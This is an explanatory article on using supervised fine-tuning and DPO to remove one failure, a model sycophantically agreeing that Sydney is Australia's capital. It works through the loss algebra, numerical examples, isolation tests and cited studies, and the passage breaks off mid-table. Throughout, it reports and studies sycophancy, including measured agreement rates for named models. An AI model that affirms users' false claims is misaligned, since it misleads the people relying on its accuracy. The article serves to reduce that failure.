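# Supervised fine-tuning and preference training (DPO) for teaching a language model to avoid a specific failure

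## The two training methods and what it means to isolate a failure

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training change how a language model behaves after its initial training on text, using a much smaller set of examples. In SFT, each example is a prompt with one good answer. In preference training, each example is a prompt with a better and a worse answer, and the best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO). Developers mostly use SFT and preference training for broad purposes, such as turning a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, but they can also use them when they want to remove one known fault and change nothing else.

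### A model that agrees about Sydney

A user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra". The user then insists that the capital is Sydney, and the model agrees. Researchers call this sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as a tendency to affirm the user's stance even at the cost of accuracy or sound judgment. Agreeing with the false claim is the target failure in this example, the one behaviour the developers want to remove.

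The example is simple but realistic. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used almost the same prompt, in which a user asks for the capital of France and adds that he thinks it is London. False beliefs of this sort raised the models' error rates. The fault persists in current frontier models. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave such models multiple-choice questions together with an answer that the user favoured, which was right in half of the cases. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 21% of the time.

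Training data against the Sydney failure could look like this:

| | SFT example | Preference pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | I'm sure the capital of Australia is Sydney. Can you confirm that? | I'm sure the capital of Australia is Sydney. Can you confirm that? |
| Good answer | The capital is Canberra. Sydney is the largest city. (the target) | The capital is Canberra. Sydney is the largest city. (the chosen answer) |
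| Failing answer | none | Yes, the capital of Australia is Sydney. (the rejected answer) |

### Answers as probabilities

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete.

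Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for an answer with the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters (the billions of adjustable numbers inside it). The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

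$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

$y_{<t}$ means the tokens of the answer that come before token $t$. If a three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its probability is 0.36 and its log-probability is about −1.02. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and values closer to zero mean a more likely answer.

Fine-tuning means further training of $\theta$ on new examples. The developers choose a loss, a number that is low when the model behaves as the examples show, and an optimizer lowers it by changing the parameters in many small steps. This procedure doesn't confine the change in behavior to the prompts in the data. The parameters that produce the answer about Australia also help produce answers about cooking and code, so it is hard to remove one fault without changing anything else.

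### The supervised loss

SFT lowers the following loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of prompts and target answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The bracketed term is the log-probability of the target answer, and the minus sign makes the loss fall as that answer becomes more probable. In the example, training raises the probability of "The", of "capital" after "The", and so on through the correction.

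This is the same next-token objective as in the initial training, except that developers usually mask the prompt. A textbook chapter from Manning describes this masking, which makes the model learn to predict the assistant's words and not the user's. Sebastian Raschka calls masking a choice of objective and not a universal requirement, since a loss over the full sequence makes sense when the model should generate every part of it. Masking looks like the clear choice for the Sydney failure, because the prompt contains the false claim and a loss over the whole sequence would also train the model to produce it.

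### The preference loss

DPO came out of an older and more laborious procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF usually starts with a round of SFT. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer the higher score. Finally the language model generates fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the score up. A penalty on drift from the starting model keeps this last phase in check:

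$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[ r(x,y) \right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left( \pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}} \right)$$

The reward is $r$, and the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the trained model's distribution over answers has moved from the copy's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this movement.

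Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their argument starts from a known result: the model that solves the problem above is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that relation for the reward gives

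$$r(x,y) = \beta \left[ \log Z(x) + \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \right]$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor, a sum over all possible answers that nobody can compute in practice. But a standard model of human choice, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability that a person prefers one answer depend only on the difference between the two rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly from preference pairs:

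$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right) \right]$$

Each item in $\mathcal{D}$ is now a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. The first fraction compares the chosen answer's probability under the trained model with its probability under the frozen copy, so its logarithm is positive if training has made that answer more likely. The second fraction does the same for the rejected answer. The margin is the first logarithm minus the second, before multiplying by $\beta$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert writes the whole loss in four lines of code. For each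 pair, it needs four log-probabilities, two from the model in training and two from the frozen reference model.

At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and every pair has a loss of about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the Canberra answer by 4 and lowers that of the Sydney answer by 6, so the margin is 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is still 0.31, and a wider margin would lower it noticeably. With $\beta = 0.5$, the loss is already below 0.01, and a wider margin would barely lower it. So the larger $\beta$ is, the closer the model stays to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues tried $\beta$ values from 0.05 to 5 in one of their experiments, and OpenAI lets customers set any value from 0 to 2.

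$\beta$ does not guarantee that other behaviour stays the same. The DPO loss has no separate term for the KL penalty used in the older procedure. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference methods, point out that DPO enforces the constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training. The loss also depends only on the margin between the two answers, so it does not determine how each answer's probability changes.

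According to Lambert, people did not find data and settings that made DPO work well until about autumn 2023, and models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made it popular. The original DPO experiments covered the sentiment of film reviews, summaries of forum posts and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for reinforcement learning. Further SFT on the chosen summaries did not significantly improve on the starting model. These results concern general quality, and none of the experiments tried to remove one specific fault.

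### Four tests of isolation

Training isolates a failure if the failure falls, on new prompts too, while other behaviour stays as it was. Four tests, each run before and after training, make that checkable:

1. The failure falls on the trained kind of prompt. Users insist on other wrong capitals (Istanbul for Turkey, say) in the wording that the training used, and the model corrects them.
2. The failure falls in new forms. The user objects after the model has already given the right answer, or slips the false claim into a request for a travel plan, or gets a sum wrong instead of a capital.
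3. Neighbouring good behaviour survives. A user who says "Canberra" still gets agreement, and a user who corrects a real mistake of the model still gets a changed answer.
4. Unrelated ability and style stay put. The model writes code as well as before, and its answers keep their length and tone.

The third test checks for over-correction, in which the model avoids the failure by following a cruder rule that also spoils good behaviour. For example, a model that contradicts every user who states a belief would score well when users name the wrong capital city, but it would also contradict users who name the right one.

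Knowledge editing, a field that tries to change single facts in a trained model, already uses similar tests. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists the field's three original metrics: reliability (the edited question gets the new answer), generalizability (rewordings of the question get it too) and locality (unrelated questions keep their old answers). These correspond to the first, second and fourth tests above, and they are still in use. For example, in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), an edit about Mexico's president has to carry over to the question "Who currently leads Mexico?". A behaviour also needs the third test because a fault can look the same as the acceptable behaviour closest to it. Whether "yes, you're right" is a fault, for instance, depends on what the user said.

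*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophantic from genuine agreement by comparing the user's claim, the model's response and the true answer. A response that repeats the claim counts as genuine agreement if the claim is true and as sycophantic agreement if it is false. Disagreement is likewise scored as correct or incorrect. The paper counts only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, because otherwise a model that didn't know the answer could be scored as sycophantic.

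That filter has a drawback for the neighbour test. A model that already knows the capital is Canberra will agree with a user who says so, even if it has stopped taking any notice of users. Questions that the model at first gets wrong are more revealing, and Shapira and colleagues included them. In two open-weight models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, they set to zero the 1,000 weights that contributed most to sycophantic answers. Sycophancy fell, both on new phrasings and on an entirely held-out dataset, and scores for reading, factual recall and code stayed close to the original. But the models also became less willing to accept valid corrections from experts, reference works and lookup tools. Deleting weights is not fine-tuning, so this doesn't show that SFT or DPO must do the same damage, but it does show that a repair can pass three of the tests and fail the remaining one.

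Vennemeyer and colleagues' results suggest that it may be possible to isolate a failure. By adding a fixed vector to the internal activations of a 30-billion-parameter model, they could raise sycophantic agreement and leave genuine agreement almost unchanged, so the two do not seem to depend on a single mechanism. However, they worked with simple sums and facts, and they mostly increased sycophantic agreement, which was near zero to begin with, rather than training the model to avoid it.

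Even a change that seems purely stylistic can affect unrelated behaviour, so that behaviour needs to be measured too. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* reports that models trained to sound warmer had an error rate 6.8 percentage points higher than the original models on ordinary questions, with no false belief in the prompt.

### What developers currently advise

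Two companies that have offered both methods as a service publish guidance on when to use each. Together AI recommends DPO for customers who have ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt or are refining a model that already works. It also recommends DPO for reducing specific failure modes, with the failure as the non-preferred output and the desired behaviour as the preferred one, as in the Sydney pair. It recommends SFT for customers with only one answer per prompt, and SFT followed by DPO for those whose data differ greatly from the base model's initial training data.

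OpenAI suggests the two-stage order more generally, with SFT on the preferred answers, or a subset of them, followed by DPO. Its documentation still includes this advice, but OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, it closed fine-tuning in May 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and the remaining customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027.

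Neither company backs this advice with an experiment on a single failure, and customers can learn little about isolation from the numbers they get back from a job. Together AI reports, among other things, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward, and how far the model has moved from the reference model. OpenAI checks every fine-tuned model against 13 categories of harmful content, none of which covers agreement with false claims, and tells customers to run their own evaluations. The survey by Raheja and Pochhi doesn't resolve the choice between the two methods either, because its decision guide is for choosing among preference methods and treats SFT as a baseline.

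For the Sydney failure, the case for a first round of SFT seems weaker than usual, because the model already gives the right answer when nobody pushes it and the target text is therefore close to what it already writes. Running SFT first also has a drawback for a narrow repair. In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model is the model after SFT. Any accidental change from SFT becomes part of the reference, and $\beta$ keeps the model close to that altered copy rather than to the model the developers wanted to preserve.

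## How each loss pushes on the failure

SFT and DPO differ most clearly in how one training step changes the model's choice of a single word. The algebra for that step shows where SFT's accidental changes come from and why a preference pair should, in principle, cause fewer of them.

### One choice of word

Suppose the user has insisted on Sydney, and the model has written "The capital of Australia is". The next token determines whether the answer fails. "Sydney" is the failure, and "Canberra" is the word in the developers' good answer. The token "not" is also acceptable, since it leads to "not Sydney but Canberra".

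The model's last layer gives every token $i$ in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit $z_i$, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The sum in the denominator, called the normalizer, makes the probabilities add up to one, so raising one logit lowers the probability of every other token, even if the other logits don't change.

SFT raises the log-probability of the target token $c$, here "Canberra":

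$$\log p_c = z_c - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of this expression is $1 - p_c$ with respect to the target's own logit and $-p_i$ with respect to any other logit $z_i$. A training step of size $\eta$ therefore moves the logits by

$$\Delta z_{\text{SFT}} = \eta\,(e_c - p)$$

where $p$ is the list of current probabilities and $e_c$ is a "one-hot" list, with a 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, give the same expression with the sign reversed, because they write the gradient of the loss and the optimizer moves against it.

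The step raises the target's logit and lowers every other logit by that token's current probability, whether or not the token leads to the failure. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.1 and "not" has a probability of 0.6, their logits fall by 0.1 and 0.6, even though "not" is a good way to continue.

A preference pair acts on the gap between two log-probabilities. When the chosen token $c$ and the rejected token $r$ compete at the same point in the text, both have the same normalizer, and it cancels:

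$$\log p_c - \log p_r = z_c - z_r$$

A step that widens this gap moves the logits by

$$\Delta z_{\text{pair}} = \eta\,(e_c - e_r)$$

The logit of "Canberra" goes up by $\eta$ and that of "Sydney" goes down by $\eta$, whatever their current probabilities. All other logits do not change.

Treating the two answers separately shows the same cancellation. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the chosen answer's share of the DPO gradient, which is an SFT step multiplied by a weight. The rejected answer's share is a reversed SFT step with the same weight. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) writes the whole gradient as one weight times the difference between a chosen and a rejected component. The two $p$ terms in $(e_c - p) - (e_r - p)$ cancel, which removes the pressure on every answer outside the pair.

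### A worked example

Let "Sydney" start at 0.1, "Canberra" at 0.3 and "not" at 0.6. With a step size of 1, SFT changes the three logits by −0.1, +0.7 and −0.6. A unit step along the pair direction changes them by −1, +1 and 0. Softmax then gives the following probabilities:

| | "Sydney" (failure) | "Canberra" (chosen) | "not" (other acceptable) | Failure ÷ other acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
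| Before training | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.17 |
| After the SFT step | 0.088 | 0.590 | 0.322 | 0.27 |
| After the pair step | 0.025 | 0.562 | 0.413 | 0.06 |

SFT raises "Canberra" by 0.290 and the pair step raises it by 0.262, so the two steps are similar enough in size to compare. They differ in where the gain comes from. Under SFT, 0.278 comes from "not" and only 0.012 from the failure, while under the pair step, 0.075 comes from the failure. "Not" still loses quite a lot in the pair step, but only through the normalizer.

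The SFT step makes the trained answer more likely, but it also increases the failure's share of the remaining probability. This share, shown in the last column, matters for new prompts, where the model may not use the trained word. "Sydney" has 14% of the remaining probability before training, 22% after the SFT step and 6% after the pair step.

More SFT does eventually remove the failure, but in this example it takes nine unit steps to bring "Sydney" below 0.025. By then "Canberra" has a probability of 0.93 and "not" has fallen to 0.046, so the model has nearly lost an acceptable way of answering. Real training also takes much smaller steps, and a small first step here makes the failure slightly more likely. A step of 0.1 raises "Sydney" from 0.1 to 0.1004, because SFT pushes "not" down six times as hard as "Sydney", and "Sydney" picks up some of the probability this frees. In general, a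 very small SFT step raises the probability of the failure whenever the sum of the squared probabilities (0.46 here) exceeds the combined probability of the chosen token and the failure (0.4 here).

These numbers favour the pair because they assume that the other acceptable answers are concentrated on one very likely token. If the 0.6 is instead spread over six acceptable tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, SFT pushes each of them down as hard as it pushes the failure, the ratio stays at 0.17, and the failure falls to 0.073. The pair step gives the same result as before, because it doesn't depend on how probability is divided among the other answers. The pair therefore still lowers the failure more, but SFT lowers an acceptable answer relative to the failure only if that answer is individually more likely than the failure.

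The case for the pair is strongest when the failure is rare. If "Sydney" starts at 0.001 instead, with "Canberra" at 0.3 and "not" at 0.699, a unit step of SFT lowers the failure's logit by only 0.001, and its probability rises slightly, to about 0.00105. The pair step lowers the logit by 1, whatever the starting probability, and the failure's probability drops to 0.00024. A fault that appears once in a thousand answers can still matter a great deal in a product with millions of users, and SFT on good answers barely changes its probability at such a decision point.

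*Rethinking DPO* (2025) expresses this sensitivity as the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected answer's probability. The derivative contains the factor $1/\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)$, which grows without limit as the answer gets rarer. But a given change in a logit changes a small probability by a proportionally small amount, so the two effects cancel, and the push on the logit doesn't weaken as the failure becomes rare. This is useful up to a point, but the push also continues after the failure has become negligible.

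### When the push fades

What does stop it is a weight in front of the pair direction. Write $m$ for the margin, and $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the chosen and the rejected answer's log-probability. The full DPO gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[ \sigma(-\beta m)\, (g_c - g_r) \right]$$

The difference $g_c - g_r$ gives the direction of the update, up for the chosen answer and down for the rejected one. The weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ lies between 0 and 1. Every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, and the weight shrinks as the margin grows. If training reverses a pair and makes its margin negative, the weight rises above 0.5 and the pair has a larger effect on the update. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the weight can make the model degenerate. This is plausible because $e_c - e_r$ on its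 own never shrinks and would push the two logits apart for as long as training lasts.

How soon the push fades depends on $\beta$. The weight falls to 0.01, a fiftieth of its starting value, when $\beta m$ reaches about 4.6:

| $\beta$ | Margin at a weight of 0.01 | Growth in the odds of chosen over rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | about 10²⁰ times |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | about 9,800 times |
| 1 | 4.6 | 99 times |

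A factor of 10²⁰ is absurd for a single token but less absurd for a whole answer, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over many tokens. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, tracked 512 fixed pairs while they trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write code. At the end of training, the average margin was about 10 when the rejected answers came from the model itself and about 53 when they came from a much smaller model. With a small $\beta$, then, a pair can keep changing the model long after the model has stopped producing the failure.

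Conversely, the margin can be wide while the failing answer is still the more likely one, because the margin measures movement relative to the reference model. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. In their example, the reference model's log-probability for the good answer is 3 below that of the bad one, which makes the bad answer about 20 times as likely. Training narrows the gap to 1, so the bad answer is still 2.7 times as likely. The margin is now 2, and with $\beta = 1$ the weight has already fallen to 0.119, about a quarter of its initial value.

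Because the model already tends to produce the target failure, such pairs may be common in a repair. Yuan and colleagues found them common in general preference data too. In UltraFeedback, a large public set of preference pairs, even the best of the three reference models they tested preferred the rejected answer in about 45% of cases. They propose treating the reference model as neutral on such pairs, which in the example above would bring the weight back up to 0.73. They report an average relative gain of 41.2% over ordinary DPO on general instruction-following, but they did not test the removal of a single fault. A smaller $\beta$ also helps. At $\beta = 0.1$ the weight in their example would still be 0.45, but the model would be tied less closely to the reference model.

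SFT's push on the target token is $1 - p_c$, which shrinks as the target approaches certainty. If the model already gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95, an SFT example has little effect at that token, even if most of the remaining 0.05 belongs to "Sydney". By contrast, a DPO pair with a margin of 0 still pushes as hard as it did at the start of training.

### From one word to a whole answer

Real answers contain many tokens, and the gradient for each answer is a sum over them. Take this pair:

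- Chosen: The capital of Australia is Canberra.
- Rejected: The capital of Australia is Sydney.

Both answers follow the same prompt and begin with the same five words, "The capital of Australia is". Each token in this opening therefore has the same log-probability and the same gradient in both answers. The subtraction cancels these gradients, so DPO neither encourages nor discourages the opening. The cancellation is exact in a network of any size because the model performs the same computation on these tokens in both answers.

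At the sixth word the contexts are still the same but the tokens differ, so this is the single choice worked out above. After that, the contexts differ too. Both answers end in a full stop, but it follows "Canberra" in the chosen answer and "Sydney" in the rejected one. Suppose the model gives the full stop a probability of 0.9 after "Canberra" and 0.8 after "Sydney". The chosen answer then raises the full stop's logit by 0.1 after "Canberra", and the rejected answer lowers it by 0.2 after "Sydney". If the network represented the two contexts identically, the leftover change would be a drop of 0.1. It represents them similarly but not identically, so the two pushes cancel only in part. The leftover changes are small here because the model already gave the full stop a high probability, but a long answer that diverges early may have hundreds of them.

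The two answers in the previous section's table differ from the first token, where the chosen answer has "The" and the rejected answer has "Yes", so nothing cancels exactly. A model could learn from this pair only to open with "The" instead of "Yes" when a user asks for confirmation. That would fix the Sydney answer but spoil the answer to a user who correctly says "Canberra".

Nothing cancels in SFT, because there is no rejected response to subtract. The loss pushes up the logit of every target token in proportion to one minus the probability the model gives that token. Suppose a target has forty tokens, and the model gives the decisive word a probability of 0.3 and every other token 0.8. The upward pushes add up to 8.5, of which the decisive word supplies only 0.7. The rest comes from the other 39 tokens, which reflect how the writer phrased the target.

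### What the examples carry with them

SFT trains on every token of the target answers, so the model learns whatever is regular in them. If the answers are short, training raises the probability of the end-of-answer token, and the model learns to be brief. If they are apologetic, full of bullet points, or contain a wrong date, it learns that too. DPO trains on the differences between the two answers in a pair. If both are short and contain the same wrong date, DPO puts little or no pressure on the model to be brief or to repeat the date.

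Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this with a property that anyone can count, the number of section headings in bold type. Before training, a Llama model of 3 billion parameters wrote 5.9 such sections per answer on average. They then trained it on answers with a controlled number of sections:

| Training | Sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
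| SFT on answers with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on answers with three sections lowered the model's section count towards three. DPO with the same answers as the chosen ones, and two-section answers as the rejected ones, raised the count sharply because the pairs rewarded having more sections, not having exactly three. When the chosen and rejected answers had the same number of sections, DPO barely changed the count. This is the best evidence here that the cancellation happens in a real network as well as in theory, at least for one surface feature.

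The 81.1 also shows that preference training can overshoot. The model turned nearly every word into a heading because the pairs favored more sections without setting a limit. SFT can overshoot too, as the 24.6 shows. Geng and colleagues wanted more sections, so they could count the 81.1 as a success. For a developer who wants less sycophancy, the comparable outcome would be a model that over-corrects by simply learning to disagree more.

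The same contrast appears when the chosen answers are weak. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on preference data in which even the chosen answers came from weaker models. SFT on the chosen answers lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5. *Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a model trained to reason through math problems, where SFT on a weaker model's solutions made it worse and DPO on pairs from weak models made it better. For a narrow repair, these results suggest that poorly written chosen answers do less damage in DPO pairs than as SFT targets. Developers using SFT can also avoid much of that damage by having the model write its own targets and keeping only those without the failure.

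The two responses in a pair can, however, differ in more ways than the developers had in mind. Lee and colleagues built pairs from 3,500 mathematical problems in all four combinations of right and wrong final answers, and trained a model on each combination. All four raised the model's mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even the one in which the chosen solution was wrong and the rejected one was right. That combination should have lowered the score if the model had learned mainly from the final answers. The gains are small, and right-over-wrong pairs still produced the largest one, so the correctness of the final answer did have some effect. But the solutions must also have differed in other ways, and Lee and colleagues point to the quality of the reasoning steps.

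Cai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by changing only the rejected answers and keeping the prompts and chosen answers fixed. Incorrect programs still helped more than gibberish of the same length when they were matched with the wrong prompts, and to some extent even when their tokens were shuffled. A model can't learn to avoid a specific mistake in one task from a shuffled program for another, so at least part of what it learned from these pairs was something general about code.

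An example from the same paper shows what a well-separated pair would do instead. The task is to return the largest number in a list, and the correct program is `max(xs)`. Cai and colleagues describe each program by two features. The first is +1 if the program selects the maximum and −1 if it selects the minimum. The second is 1 if the program wrongly replaces negative results with zero, and 0 otherwise. The correct program is therefore (1, 0).

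- If the rejected program is `min(xs)`, with features (−1, 0), the difference is (2, 0). Training strengthens the preference for the maximum.
- If the rejected program is `max(0, max(xs))`, with features (1, 1), the difference is (0, −1). Training leaves the preference for the maximum alone and acts only against the zero.

The second pair does what a repair needs. In their model of DPO, which treats the features as fixed, each pair pushes only along this difference, with the weight that starts at one half and shrinks. Their goal was to make models better programmers overall, and near misses like the one in the second pair were not the most useful rejected answers for that. This doesn't make near misses worse for isolating a failure, because an example that changes only one thing is almost the opposite of one that teaches a lot.

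### Shared weights

The three-option table treats each logit as if training could set it separately. In a network, all answers share the same weights, so a step on one prompt moves the logits on others as well. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses a standard approximation for how training on prompt $x$ affects another prompt $x'$:

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\; A(x')\; K(x', x)\; G(x, y)$$

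The table describes $G$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the trained prompt. $K$ measures how much a weight update that changes the logits on $x$ also changes those on $x'$, and $A$ converts the resulting change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. The approximation holds for small steps and, in this form, for the first token of an answer.

On this account a pair still has an advantage, because $G$ contains fewer pushes to pass on. At the decisive word, SFT pushes on every token with any real probability, while the pair pushes on only two. But $K$ has an entry for every pair of tokens, so a push on "Sydney" may also move "Melbourne", and the claim that other logits stay untouched no longer holds exactly. $K$ also transfers the change to similar prompts whether or not developers want it there. The repair should transfer to "I'm sure the capital is Istanbul"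 but not to "I'm sure the capital is Canberra", yet both closely resemble the prompt in the training data.

Measurements on real networks only partly agree with the table. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained three small code models, of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, with SFT and with DPO, and tracked the log-probabilities of several kinds of answer during training. As expected, SFT made the chosen answers more likely and the rest less likely, and DPO lowered the rejected answers and their close variants the most. But DPO also made the chosen answers less likely, which can't happen in the table because a pair step there always makes the chosen token more likely.

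### Answers outside the pair

The DPO loss uses only two answers per prompt and does not directly limit where the remaining probability goes. Yin and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. The reference model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the chosen answer, 0.2 to the rejected answer, and 0.5 to a third answer that nobody has rated. A model that changes these to 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero, even though the chosen answer has become less likely. The SFT loss reaches zero only when the chosen answer has a probability of 1.

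In the three-option table, pair steps would never lead to that outcome, because the chosen token always gains on the unrated one. But after the two answers diverge, the loss pushes down the rejected answer's tokens in contexts where no chosen token offsets the push. This push has the form $p - e_r$. It raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely alternative gains most. With the worked example's starting values, one unit step against "Sydney" raises "not" from 0.6 to 0.71 and lowers "Canberra" from 0.3 to 0.26. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) named this the squeezing effect. In long training runs, it can damage answers that the developers did not mean to change.

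Whether this matters for the Sydney failure depends on the model's most likely alternative to "Sydney". If that is "not", the probability that "Sydney" loses goes to a good answer. If it is "Melbourne", the model could reach a low loss and still name a wrong capital.

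## Building a pair so that only the failure differs

DPO trains a model on the differences between the two answers in a pair, without distinguishing the failure from any other difference. If the chosen answers in a dataset also differ consistently from the rejected ones in some other way, such as length or tone, the model learns that difference too, and sometimes learns it instead of learning to avoid the failure.

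### Meeting the loss without the repair

The Sydney pair from the first section has this problem. Its chosen answer has two sentences, the second about Sydney being the largest city, while its rejected answer has only one.

Suppose the model initially has a 0.8 probability of stopping after one sentence, and training only lowers this to 0.008. Stopping is now a hundred times less likely, so the rejected answer's log-probability falls by 4.6. The probability of continuing rises from 0.2 to 0.992, which adds 1.6 to the chosen answer's log-probability. The margin is now 6.2, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.04. But the model is exactly as likely to name Sydney as before, because it has only learned to add a second sentence, which may also be about Sydney.

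Real training would probably change both the length and the city, in proportions that are hard to predict. Park and Ermon (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO significantly exploits length in summarization and dialogue. They added a regularization term to counter this and report improvements of up to 20% in win rates when controlling for length.

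An unwanted difference doesn't have to appear in every pair. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out which model minimizes the DPO loss when the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_c$ and $\pi_r$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left( \frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

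With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10. Suppose 60% of the chosen answers and 50% of the rejected ones contain a bulleted list, and the answers are otherwise alike. The odds of a list are then 1.5 times as high among the chosen answers, and the optimum multiplies the model's original odds of writing a list by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that used lists in half of its answers would then use them in 98%. Training normally stops well short of this optimum, but a modest imbalance in the data can still produce a much larger one in the model.

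Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, measure how well such a feature gives away the label. They ask how often someone would pick the chosen answer by looking only at that feature and tossing a coin in case of a tie. If the same two models always write the chosen and the rejected answers, and the feature appears in shares $p_c$ and $p_r$ of their answers, the accuracy is

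$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

An accuracy of 50% means the feature carries no information about the label. The lists above give 55%. Adding more pairs doesn't lower this, because the two frequencies depend on the models that wrote the answers.

A feature that is balanced over the whole dataset can still predict the label within each topic. Suppose lists appear in 80% of the chosen and 20% of the rejected answers about mathematics, but in 20% of the chosen and 80% of the rejected answers about travel. With equally many prompts on each topic, lists predict nothing overall, but within each topic they predict the label 80% of the time. A model can then learn to use lists for mathematics and avoid them for travel.

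Developers who want training to correct only the failure can first run the same check within each topic on length, opening words, formatting and any other feature they can count. Ideally, only the failure would score well above one half.

### Where the two answers come from

Developers can get the two answers in four main ways, and each leaves different accidental differences in the pair:

| Source | Rejected answer | Chosen answer | What else differs | Would the model write this failure? |
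|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling the model until it fails | Yes, you're right, it's Sydney. | It's actually Canberra. | Whatever goes along with the failure in the model's own writing | Yes |
| Planting the failure in a good answer | The capital is Sydney. | The capital is Canberra. | Almost nothing | Not necessarily |
| Editing a failed answer | Yes, you're right, it's Sydney. | Not quite, it's Canberra. | The editor's wording and any extra improvements | Yes |
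| Taking the answers from two models | Yes, it's Sydney. | Many people assume it's Sydney, but the capital is Canberra, a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. | Length, tone, knowledge and everything else that separates the two models | Only for certain if it wrote the rejected answer |

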